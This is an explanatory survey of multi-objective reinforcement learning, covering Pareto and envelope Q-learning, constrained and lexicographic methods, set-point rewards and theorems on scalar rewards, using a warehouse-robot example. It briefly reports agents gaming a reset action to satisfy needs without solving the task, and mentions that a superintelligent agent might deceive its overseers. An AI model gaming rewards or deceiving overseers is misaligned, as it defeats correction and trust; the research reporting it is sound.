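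Ordinary Q-learning keeps one estimated return for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. When returns are vectors, there may be no best action, since one action can be better for deliveries and another for safety. Pareto Q-learning therefore stores a set of vectors for each state and action, one for each worthwhile compromise still achievable after the action.

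In a world where each action always leads to the same next state, an update goes as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward vector and arrives in state s′.
2. It updates its average reward vector r̄ for that state and action.
3. It gathers the vectors stored for all the actions in s′ and discards any that another one dominates.
4. It multiplies each remaining vector by the discount γ and adds r̄. The results are the new set for s and a.

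Written as a formula, with ND for the operation that keeps only non-dominated vectors:

Q(s, a) = { r̄(s, a) + γv : v ∈ ND(all vectors stored for s′) }

Suppose the robot is at a junction and γ is 1. The main aisle earns 2 for deliveries and 0 for safety, written (2, 0), and leads to a place where the stored vectors are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). The robot discards (1, 1), adds (2, 0) to the others, and stores (5, 1) and (3, 3) for the main aisle. The side aisle earns (0, 2) and leads to a place with (3, 0) and (1, 2), which gives (3, 2) and (1, 4). Across both aisles, the robot can drop (3, 2) because (3, 3) dominates it, which leaves (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) as the three compromises.

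To act, the robot needs to know which compromise the owner wants. If it is (3, 3), the robot takes the main aisle, subtracts the (2, 0) it has just earned, and at the next place looks for an action that offers (1, 3). It repeats this at every step. The state alone no longer determines which action to take, since another robot in the same place might be pursuing (3, 1).

The algorithm doesn't need weights during learning, and it can keep compromises that no weighted sum would select, but it has to maintain a table of sets. When an action can lead to several states, the agent also has to combine vectors from each state's set, which multiplies the possibilities. A table with a row for every camera image is infeasible, and the sets can grow large, so later work has mostly moved to neural networks.

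### One network for every set of weights

A neural network can take the objectives' weights as an input alongside the state, so that a single network represents a whole family of policies. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes one such method, envelope Q-learning. For a state s and weights ω, the network outputs a vector Q(s, a, ω) for each action, with one estimated return per objective. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum ω · Q(s, a, ω), and changing ω changes its behaviour.

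Training works like this. At the start of each episode the agent draws random weights and acts on them, with some random actions mixed in. It stores every step with the full reward vector. Because the record of a step doesn't depend on the weights in force at the time, the agent can later reuse it to learn about other weights. For each stored step and each sampled ω, it computes a target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, ω\*), where a\* and ω\* maximise ω · Q(s′, a′, ω′) over all actions a′ and weights ω′

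It then adjusts the network so that Q(s, a, ω) moves towards y.

Unusually, Envelope Q-learning searches over other weights ω′ when it builds the target for ω. Suppose ω gives both objectives a weight of 0.5. For the next state, the network's best estimate under ω is (4, 4), which is worth 4. But the agent has already found something better while acting on different weights, and under those the network predicts (9, 1), which is worth 5 under ω. A simpler method would build its target from (4, 4), the estimate for ω itself, but Envelope Q-learning uses (9, 1). With a reward of (1, 0) and γ = 0.9, the target is (9.1, 0.9) instead of (4.6, 3.6), so what the agent learns under one set of weights immediately helps it under others.

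Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact version of this update converges to estimates with the best achievable utility for every ω. The proof doesn't cover the neural network, which approximates the search using a small sample of weights. The network is also hard to train on the vector target alone, so training gradually shifts from matching the whole vector to matching only its weighted sum.

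They compared it with the simpler method on four tasks, with five training runs each. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, such as collecting coins and staying alive, its average utility over random weights was 321, against 163 for the simpler method, though results varied widely between runs. The difference was much smaller in a restaurant-booking dialogue task, at 2.65 against 2.38. In that task, the agent's success rate also rose as users put more weight on success, while the success rates of single-objective agents stayed flat.

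They also tested whether the trained agent could infer hidden weights from scalar rewards alone, by trying different weights as inputs and keeping those that earned the most reward. In a task where the agent looks for fruit with particular nutrients, it put at least 75% of the weight on the right nutrient within 15 episodes in all six cases. It was less reliable in Super Mario, where it gave the right objective the largest weight in only three of five cases after 100 episodes. An owner who can score results but can't state weights may therefore still find such a network useful.

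All of this assumes a weighted sum. The network is meant to learn the convex coverage set, so if the three warehouse modes were the only options, it would not select balanced mode for any input.

### Methods from 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make preference-conditioned policies learn from less data, reach more of the Pareto front and transfer to new tasks. Much of this work still relies on single-objective learning inside the algorithm. In a doctoral dissertation, Ropke (2026) extends established single-objective methods to learning the Pareto front by decomposing a multi-objective problem into simpler ones.

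Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from research on agents that explore before they know the reward. Their agent learns a general summary of where its actions lead. To get a policy for particular weights, it computes the weighted reward for a sample of stored steps and turns the result into a code that it feeds to its networks. An existing reward-free method did poorly when applied directly, so they use the sampled weights to steer exploration towards relevant behaviour.

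They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with up to five objectives, and on each it was the best or close to the best of the methods compared. When the agent was trained on only a few weightings, namely equal weights and those that put everything on one objective, its results barely fell, while those of the two strongest competing methods fell noticeably. Because the code depends only on rewards for stored steps, a user can add an objective after training. An agent trained on a hopping robot with two objectives handled versions with three and four without retraining, although this test compared it only with the original reward-free method, which was already weak on these tasks.

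Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, drop the weighted sum. They start from an ideal point that is at least as good as anything achievable on each objective, and penalise the largest weighted shortfall from it. If the ideal for the warehouse robot is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, fast mode falls short by 10 on safety and careful mode by 10 on deliveries. Balanced mode falls short by only 6 on each, so it wins. Their actual formula is a smoothed version of this rule:

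u = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ)

Here Iₖ is the ideal value for objective k, fₖ is the policy's average return on it, and τ controls the smoothing.

For finite problems where policies may randomise, they prove that each choice of strictly positive weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal value vector, and that every Pareto-optimal vector results from some choice of weights. The vector also changes smoothly with the weights, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. With a weighted sum, by contrast, a tiny change in the weights can make the agent jump from one extreme to another, as the warehouse robot does at 0.5. An owner who adjusts the weights while a robot is working would presumably prefer smooth changes.

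The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, so Kubo and colleagues tested those separately. They ranked six methods on eight tasks by hypervolume. This measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a method's policies dominate, starting from a poor reference point. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, against 4.25 for the weighted sum. When the methods were ranked by average utility, the gap was narrower, at 3.12 against 3.88. Covering more of the Pareto front doesn't necessarily make a typical user much better off, at least when utility is averaged over many possible preferences.

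*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy, FP2, on recorded behaviour from simulated robots. A user can steer FP2 with numerical weights or with text such as "run economically". In tests where the training data left out 30% of the range of preferences, FP2 beat the previous best method on hypervolume in 11 of 12 settings that used expert data. The improvements were small, with a median of about 1% over a wider set of 36 comparisons, but the policies were spread much more evenly along the Pareto front. Another 1,000 training steps on the missing preferences raised hypervolume in five of six tasks and lowered it slightly in the other. The text instructions came from fixed templates, and removing them made little difference in most tasks.

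These methods are getting better at offering a choice, but the experiments still use live or recorded episodes, and the agent receives the weights as an explicit input.

### Reviewing and adjusting a running agent

A set of policies is useful only if someone can tell when to switch between them. Vamplew and colleagues propose a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent learns a set of policies, an overseer or a utility function selects one, and the agent carries it out. The overseer then reviews the results, either after an incident or at a routine inspection, and decides what to change. The overseer is normally a person, but they allow for it to be the agent itself or another AI.

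The review depends on finding out what went wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine an owner asking a household robot why it smashed a vase instead of swerving. A robot with one combined value could reply only that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%.

The owner can now tell which repair is needed. If the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, it needs more training. If the prediction was right but a bump would only have annoyed the dog, the robot gave that small risk too much weight, and the owner can select another policy from the set without retraining. A third possibility is that an objective is missing. In another of their examples, a traffic controller keeps a city's total pollution low but lets it build up around a school, so the designers have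 to split pollution into two objectives and retrain the system.

Keeping the objectives separate can also help an agent recognise when it should ask for guidance. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system identifies it as an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, product damage and production. If the system also tracks its uncertainty about which trade-off people would want, it can call a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, and the system has to act and report the decision for review afterwards. Separate objectives address the problem of arbitrary exchange rates better than a single reward does, because the agent at least has separate quantities to be uncertain about. The agent still needs a good estimate of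 that uncertainty, which separating the objectives doesn't provide.

Vamplew and colleagues propose the cycle but report no experiment with it. An agent that maximises a weighted sum could get some of the same benefits by keeping separate predictions purely for its explanations. Switching without retraining is harder for such an agent to imitate, but it works only if the set contains the policy the overseer wants and the predictions for that policy are still accurate. A robot that has run in fast mode for a year has little recent experience of careful mode, and the warehouse may have changed in the meantime.

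A lifelong agent also has to switch policies from whatever state it is in. According to the survey, whether a policy belongs in a coverage set can depend on the starting state. A set computed for a new robot in a tidy warehouse may therefore not suit one with a worn battery and a blocked aisle. The agent would need to keep updating the whole set, including the policies it isn't using.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They argue that attempting oversight is still better than not, and that separate objectives would make such an agent more transparent than a single objective would, though this would not guarantee that anyone could manage it.

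## The view that some objectives should be limits or priorities

A weight on safety sets how much of another objective makes up for a loss of safety. If the warehouse owner gives deliveries and safety margin equal weight, one extra delivery makes up for one lost unit of margin, however little margin remains. Some researchers think that certain objectives shouldn't be traded off this way. If the robot must not sacrifice safety, they think its designer should set a required level of safety or rank safety above everything else, and let the robot pursue deliveries only as far as that rule allows.

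### Limits and multipliers

The standard way to write down a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for an agent that runs without end:

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here V₀ is the long-run average of the main objective under policy π, and each other objective's average Vᵢ must be at least cᵢ.

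Suppose the warehouse owner wants as many deliveries as possible with an average safety margin of at least 3. As before, fast mode scores 10 on deliveries and 0 on safety, careful mode scores 0 and 10, and balanced mode scores 4 on both. If the robot works in fast mode on a share p of days and in careful mode on the rest, it averages 10p deliveries and a margin of 10(1 − p), so p can be at most 0.7. The best schedule is fast mode on 70% of days and careful mode on 30%, which averages 7 deliveries and a margin of 3. Balanced mode doesn't help. Using it on three days in four, with fast mode on the fourth, gives the same margin but only 5.5 deliveries.

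This limit applies to the average, and on most days the margin is 0. An owner who needs a margin of 3 every day has to settle for balanced mode and 4 deliveries.

Learning algorithms usually turn the limit into an extra term in the score, with an adjustable weight λ (lambda) called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = deliveries + λ(safety − 3)

| Mode | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
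| Fast | 10 − 3λ | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Careful | 7λ | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Balanced | 4 + λ | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Fast mode scores higher when λ is below 1, and careful mode scores higher when it is above 1. The higher of the two scores is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 7, the number of deliveries in the best schedule. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that these two numbers always match in problems of this kind. The multiplier also measures how many deliveries the owner loses for each unit added to the safety limit. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 would change the best schedule to 60% fast and 40% careful, which averages (6, 4), one delivery fewer.

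Nobody has to know in advance that the right value is 1, because the agent can adjust λ as it works:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(safety − 3))

In this rule, safety is the average margin since the last update and η (eta) is a step size. The multiplier rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while it has margin to spare. With η = 0.1, one update a day and λ starting at 0, the robot works in fast mode for four days while λ climbs to 1.2. Careful mode then has the higher score, and one careful day brings λ down to 0.5. Two fast days raise it to 1.1, and another careful day lowers it to 0.4. From the sixth day, the robot repeats a ten-day cycle with seven fast days and three careful ones.

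The rule works because λ tracks the total shortfall, rising by 0.1 for each missing unit of margin and falling by 0.1 for each surplus unit. Since λ never goes above 1.3 in this example, the total shortfall never exceeds 13 units, which averages less than 0.04 a day over a year.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version. Along one endless run, the averages meet every limit with probability 1, and the main objective comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible average, where B is the furthest any limited reward can be from its limit. For the robot, B is 7, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2.45 deliveries a day, although the ten-day cycle loses none. The guarantee suits a lifelong agent well because it covers a single uninterrupted run, but the proof assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, that the agent already knows the best behaviour for each value of λ, and that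 some policy meets every limit with some margin.

### Is a multiplier only a weight?

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that L is itself a weighted sum, but the constrained method does more than compute a weight that an engineer would otherwise guess. The robot gets the right mixture of fast and careful modes only because the multiplier keeps changing. At λ = 1, the two modes and every mixture of them tie at 7, so that weight alone doesn't favor the 70/30 schedule over permanent fast mode, which has no safety margin. With any other fixed weight, the robot stays in one mode forever.

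Their example is an agent that moves between a base and two regions. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. It can't stay at the base for two steps in a row, but it can stay in a region for any number of steps. One solution is to choose between the two available moves by coin toss at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places.

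No fixed weights single out that solution. If both regions have weights below the base's weight of 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region has the largest weight, the agent goes there and never leaves. If all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by treating the multipliers as part of the state and training a policy on many values of them to learn the best behaviour for each. This is a preference-conditioned policy whose weights come from the update rule instead of a person. After training, the policy stays fixed while the multipliers keep changing, so the agent switches behaviour as shortfalls build up.

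In the small problem, the agent divided its time correctly on average, but not within any single ten-step stretch. Another experiment used a larger arena with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four limits.

A more common method keeps a single policy and retrains it as the multiplier changes. In the small problem, that policy took roughly 8,000 ten-step stretches to change its behaviour after the multiplier crossed the critical value, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

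A defender of scalar reward can correctly point out that the multiplier is a running tally, and that once the tally is included in the state, one formula gives the reward at every step. But the weights in that formula are not fixed, because the weight on safety changes with the tally.

A tally can also enforce stricter limits than an average can. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier design by Sootla and colleagues that aims to meet the limit on practically every run by making the reward minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowance. The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove how much reward the agent can lose and how far it can exceed the limit.

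### Rewards that change as the agent learns

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, generalise the idea of a moving weight. They describe a policy by how it divides its time, with d(s, a) for the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum in which each share counts in proportion to its reward:

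maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

A convex Markov decision process instead minimises f(d), where f can be any convex function, so its value at a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of its values at the parts. Special cases include constrained problems, imitating an expert, and exploring as evenly as possible.

They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same best policies as f. This is because every fixed reward has at least one best policy that never randomises, but for some functions f, every best policy randomises.

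Their solution is a game between two algorithms. In each round, one sets a reward based on how the agent has spent its time so far, and the other learns to maximise it. Suppose a robot should divide its time equally between patrolling aisles A and B, and f is half the sum of the squared differences between each aisle's share of the time and 0.5. The reward for each aisle is then 0.5 minus its share so far. After a first day in aisle A, the rewards are −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the robot patrols B. After the second day, the shares are equal and both rewards are 0, so the robot may patrol either aisle. If it picks A again, B has the higher reward on the fourth day.

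Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies approaches the best solution. With suitable algorithms, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers only the average, so the policy from any single round may be poor.

This result partly supports both sides. The agent maximises a scalar reward in every round, and one of the paper's co-authors, Satinder Singh, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. But the designer's goal is in f, and the rewards are temporary and derived from it. An engineer who kept one of those rewards for the robot's whole life would get the wrong behaviour.

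Until recently, most guarantees for such goals covered only problems small enough to list every state in a table. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends them to larger problems. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates how the current policy spends its time, recalculates the reward and improves the policy. In the more efficient version, the number of runs needed to get within ε of the best result, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies, grows as 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary rewards. However, the environment must have a simple mathematical structure, and the agent still learns in episodes.

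### Strict priority

A designer who can't name a minimum can rank the objectives instead. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policies by repeated filtering:

Π₀ = all policies

Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ whose return on objective i is within εᵢ of the best in Πᵢ₋₁

When every tolerance ε is zero, this is strict lexicographic priority, named for its similarity to alphabetical order. Gábor and colleagues proposed a learning algorithm for it in 1998 that corresponds to the zero-tolerance case of one of Skalse's algorithms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, in general, no ordinary scalar reward can reproduce such a ranking.

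The usual objection to strict priorities is that a trivial gain on the first objective outranks any loss on the second. A robot that ranks safety first would choose careful mode and deliver nothing. It would also give up 500 deliveries for a hundredth of a unit of margin. The continuity axiom rules out such a ranking, and most owners who say that safety comes first probably don't mean it that literally.

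One reply is to allow some tolerance. If the robot is choosing a single mode and may fall 6 units short of the best margin, balanced mode qualifies and is chosen because it makes more deliveries. But small tolerances can add up when the agent applies them to each decision. Skalse and colleagues show that a tolerance of τ per decision can reduce performance on the first objective by up to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10, or a hundred times the tolerance. The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1, as it would for an agent that must give weight to distant rewards.

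Another reply is to stop counting improvements in an objective once it is good enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes giving each objective except the last a threshold τᵢ and comparing min(Vᵢ, τᵢ) instead of Vᵢ. With a threshold of 3 on safety, balanced and careful modes both count as 3, so the agent chooses balanced mode because it makes more deliveries. If the agent can mix modes, it again chooses the 70/30 schedule. When the agent can meet all the thresholds at once, the order of the thresholded objectives makes no difference, and the problem is an ordinary constrained one.

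Policies that follow a ranking of objectives are hard to learn. The equation that Q-learning uses to build long-term values from short-term ones doesn't hold for thresholded priorities. Tercan and Prabhu found that adaptations of Q-learning often fail even on a common type of task, where the agent should put reaching a goal ahead of secondary objectives along the way. They propose adjusting the policy directly instead, using changes that improve one objective without harming those ranked above it.

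Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks. In a grid with unsafe squares, two of their algorithms were about as safe as the safer constrained methods and earned the most reward. A third was the safest of all but earned no reward, an example of the careful-mode problem. In a busy road junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the ranked ones still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, which seems generous because the car reached its destination more often but crashed just as much. Their algorithms' safety guarantees also apply only once learning has finished, which is a problem for an agent that never stops learning.

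### The worst-off objective

Some owners don't want to rank the objectives, only to make sure that none of them does badly. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the lowest expected return:

maximise minₖ Jₖ(π)

Here Jₖ is the expected return on objective k. The robot's best single mode is balanced, with a minimum return of 4. An equal mix of the fast and careful modes is better, because its returns average (5, 5).

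Park and colleagues show that the best value can be found by searching over weights. For each set of weights, the agent finds the policy with the highest weighted sum, and the right weights are those for which that sum is lowest. For the robot, both weights are 0.5 and the sum is 5. These weights again don't identify the policy, because the fast and careful modes tie and each has a minimum of 0. Park and colleagues work through almost the same case, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

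They break the tie with a small bonus for acting unpredictably. In their example, a bonus of strength 0.1 makes the agent choose each of the two extreme actions 49.8% of the time. Such a bonus could also produce the 70/30 schedule from a fixed multiplier slightly below 1, so the claim that no fixed weight can produce that schedule applies only to agents without the bonus. But the schedule would be fragile, because with a bonus of 0.1, raising the multiplier by less than 2% would turn 70/30 into 30/70.

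Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a wider class of fairness rules. They find that policies that randomise or take account of the rewards earned so far are fairer than policies that do neither. For the robot, this means alternating between fast and careful modes, or choosing between them by coin toss, instead of staying in balanced mode.

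Under the worst-off rule, the choice of units acts as an implicit set of weights. If the owner measured the safety margin in units ten times smaller, careful mode would score (0, 100), and the rule would run the robot in fast mode on ten days out of eleven, even though neither the warehouse nor the owner's wishes had changed.

### Set-points

Animals don't want unlimited water. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model this by giving each internal quantity hᵢ, such as blood glucose or temperature, an ideal level hᵢ\*, its set-point. The drive D measures how far the animal is from all its set-points together, and reward is the reduction in drive:

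D = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D before − D after

The exponents n and m control the shape, and Keramati and Gutkin take n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of water gets a reward of 5 for the first unit, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. A fourth unit would overshoot the set-point and earn −1. An urgent need also reduces the reward for meeting other needs. If the same animal is also 5 units short of food, the first unit of water earns a reward of only about 1.25. A robot with set-points for battery charge and deliveries would likewise gain less from a delivery as its battery ran down. For a safety objective, a designer would probably want a one-sided version that doesn't penalize a safety margin larger than the set-point.

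This reward is a single number, so it fits the scalar view as long as the needs are part of the state. It differs from a fixed weighted sum because the trade-off between needs depends on how urgent each one is.

Without discounting, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happened in between, so a long thirst doesn't reduce the total if the animal drinks eventually. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximising reward is the same as minimising discounted deviations from the set-points. If a lifelong agent instead maximises average reward per step, its average over an endless run is zero under any policy that keeps the drive within some bound, however large. Its designer should therefore penalise the drive itself at every step.

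Agents can exploit set-points even though a satisfied need gives no further reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in a grid world where agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and in some runs an easy action reset all three needs. The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it.

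This behaviour did not earn the highest reward available. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75, however it used the reset. Metoyer checked 200 layouts, and each had a solution that earned more, but the learning algorithm didn't find it. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, the agent succeeded at the task in every run, whereas with a penalty of 0.01 it succeeded in only 3 of 20. The experiment used one learning algorithm and short episodes, so the numbers may not carry over to other agents. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let a robot reset its own safety reading.

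### Choosing a limit, and failing to meet it

With a limit, someone still has to decide that the margin should be 3 and not 2 or 5, and that decision implies some odd trade-offs. The robot must give up any number of deliveries to raise the margin to 3, but beyond that it won't give up a tenth of a delivery for 5 more units.

Defenders of limits reply that they are easier to choose well. An owner can say what a margin of 3 means without knowing the robot's options, but the weight that produces that margin depends on how the environment works, which the agent is meant to learn. The owner can also check the multiplier afterwards and reconsider the limit. If the multiplier had settled at 50 instead of 1, the last unit of safety would mean 50 fewer deliveries, and the limit might be too strict. A limit alone gives the agent no reason to increase the margin beyond 3, but a designer can provide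 one by also giving safety a small weight in the main objective.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. Suppose a blocked aisle reduces the margin in careful mode to 1 and in the other two modes to 0. Careful mode now makes ten fewer deliveries than fast mode for one extra unit of margin, so the robot won't choose it until λ reaches 10. λ starts at 1 and rises by 0.3 a day, so this takes 30 days, and the robot works in fast mode with no margin the whole time. If the aisle then reopens, the robot works in careful mode for 13 days in a row to make up the accumulated shortfall, but this doesn't help the people it has already passed too closely.

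Priorities handle this case better. A robot that ranks safety first, with a threshold of 3, would switch to careful mode on the first day, because a margin of 1 is the best available. Skalse and colleagues recommend ranking when nobody knows what level of safety is attainable. Another option is to set the limit relative to the best achievable result. Tercan and Prabhu point out that "I need to get there in 30 minutes" may be impossible, whereas arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time is always possible. With several limits, they suggest adding them in order of importance until the agent can't meet them all, so that it gives up the least important ones first. Somebody still has to supply that order, and in a changing warehouse the agent would have to keep checking which limits it can meet.

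## Whether a single reward can express the intended trade-off

Limits, priorities and worst-off rules need special learning algorithms. A designer could avoid these algorithms by finding a scalar reward, not necessarily a weighted sum, that makes an ordinary algorithm produce the same behavior. Whether such a reward exists depends on how closely it has to match the owner's wishes and whether it can depend on past events.

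### A theorem about rankings

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat a multi-objective task as a ranking of policies that depends only on their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ, one for each objective. A scalar reward expresses the task if its expected return J gives the same ranking. The states, actions, discount and rules of the environment stay fixed. The reward must also be Markovian, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

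The reward has to rank all policies in the intended order, not just put the best one first, because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment and the agent might end up with a flawed one.

They prove that if any scalar reward expresses the task, then so does a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

So if no weighted sum gives the right ranking, no cleverer Markovian reward will either. (Some of the weights may be negative, since nothing in the definition requires more of an objective to be better.)

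The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, as in a convex Markov decision process, except that later visits count for less. A policy's expected return under any reward function is then the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its weighted visit count.

If two policies earn the same on every objective, the task ranks them equally, so J must be the same for both. A reward that gave the warehouse robot a bonus for using the left-hand aisle would violate this, because it would separate two policies with identical deliveries and safety. J and J₁ to Jₖ are all linear functions of the visit counts, and the set of achievable visit counts is convex. By linear algebra, J must then be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ, plus perhaps a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

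The result resembles a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group. If the group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Replacing members with objectives gives nearly the same statement, but the result needed a new proof. Harsanyi assumed a finite list of outcomes and every gamble over them, whereas an agent has infinitely many possible histories and can only produce the gambles that some policy leads to.

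Harsanyi's theorem also gives someone who finds its assumptions reasonable a strong argument for adding the objectives up. Skalse and Abate use similar mathematics to show how much an owner rules out by adding them up.

### Four rules that a scalar reward can't express

They apply the theorem to four common rules and find that each one fails except in special cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward can express it |
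|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the top objective, with the next one breaking ties | All objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly reversed order |
| Worst-off | By the lowest return | One objective has the lowest return under every policy |
| Threshold count | By the number of objectives that reach their targets | Every policy reaches the same targets |
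| Constrained | By the limited objective below the limit, and by the main objective once the limit is met | The two objectives rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the limit, or every policy meets it |

The special cases involve no real trade-off. For example, if the robot's safety score were below its delivery score under every policy, the worst-off rule would reduce to maximising safety.

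A large enough weight on safety can match a strict priority on safety when the robot chooses from a short list of policies, but no finite weight does so when it can also mix them in any proportion. With scores for deliveries and safety of (10, 0) in fast mode, (0, 10) in careful mode and (4, 4) in balanced mode, any weight on safety more than 1.5 times the weight on deliveries ranks the three modes by safety. If the robot instead works in fast mode on 61% of days and careful mode on the rest, it averages (6.1, 3.9). An owner who puts safety first prefers balanced mode, which is safer by 0.1 but makes 2.1 fewer deliveries. To produce that preference, a weighted sum must give safety more than 21 times the weight of deliveries. Against a mixture that scores (6.01, 3.99), it must give safety more than 201 times the weight. The required ratio grows without bound as the gap in safety shrinks.

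Few owners mean a strict priority literally, so a large finite weight may be closer to what they want. The failure of a single reward to express the constrained rule is more serious, because limits on averages are common and people usually mean them.

### How a limit breaks independence

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of constrained objectives to their violation of the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Their example is an agent that goes left or right twice, but the same problem arises for the warehouse robot if its owner wants as many deliveries as possible with an average safety margin of at least 3.

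| | On its own | Mixed half and half with careful mode |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (4, 4) | (2, 7) |
| Fast | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |

When each mode is used alone, balanced mode is better because fast mode breaks the limit. The preference reverses for the mixtures, because both meet the limit and the one with fast mode makes three more deliveries.

The same limit violates continuity. The best schedule, with 70% fast days and 30% careful ones, averages (7, 3). The owner prefers it to balanced mode, and balanced mode to fast mode. Continuity then requires some gamble between the best schedule and fast mode to be exactly as good as balanced mode, but no such gamble exists. The best schedule only just meets the limit of 3, so any chance of fast mode, however small, pulls the average below 3 and makes the gamble worse than balanced mode. With no chance of fast mode, the gamble is simply the best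 schedule, which the owner prefers to balanced mode.

Bowling and colleagues credit the general argument to Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An ordinary problem with one reward always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem may not. In his example, the agent earns a main reward and a second reward that must average at least 0. It starts on the left or on the right, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns +1 on both.

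If the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving gives the limited reward an average of −0.5, which breaks the limit. Never moving meets the limit and earns an average main reward of 0.25. Moving one time in three also meets it and earns 0.5. So the best policy randomises, and no scalar reward on the same states and actions can make it the only best policy. The best policy also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. If that were 60% of the time, the agent should move two times in three.

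Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis looks limiting for problems with constraints. He still recommends that researchers prioritize problems with one objective, because methods that adjust the weights during learning can use ordinary single-objective algorithms as subroutines.

The owner who violates independence isn't obviously unreasonable. The axiom is persuasive for a one-off gamble, where only one of the options will happen and the other shouldn't matter. Over a year, though, the robot has both fast and careful days, and they contribute to the same average. If the owner judges the record of the whole year, a year split evenly between fast and careful days is another history to rank, and the owner can rank histories this way without violating independence. The violation comes from putting a limit on the average over possible runs, which lets a safe year that might have happened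 make up for the dangerous one that did. An owner with one robot probably shouldn't accept that, although an owner with a thousand might.

### Objectives with different time scales

The theorem about rankings assumes the same discount for every objective. This is a strong assumption for a long-lived agent, since a collision matters at once and battery wear may matter only after years. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that when the discounts differ, consistently optimizing even a plain sum requires a reward that depends on history as well as the current state and action.

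In the main example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5 per day, so future play counts for little. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives the following values on the first day:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
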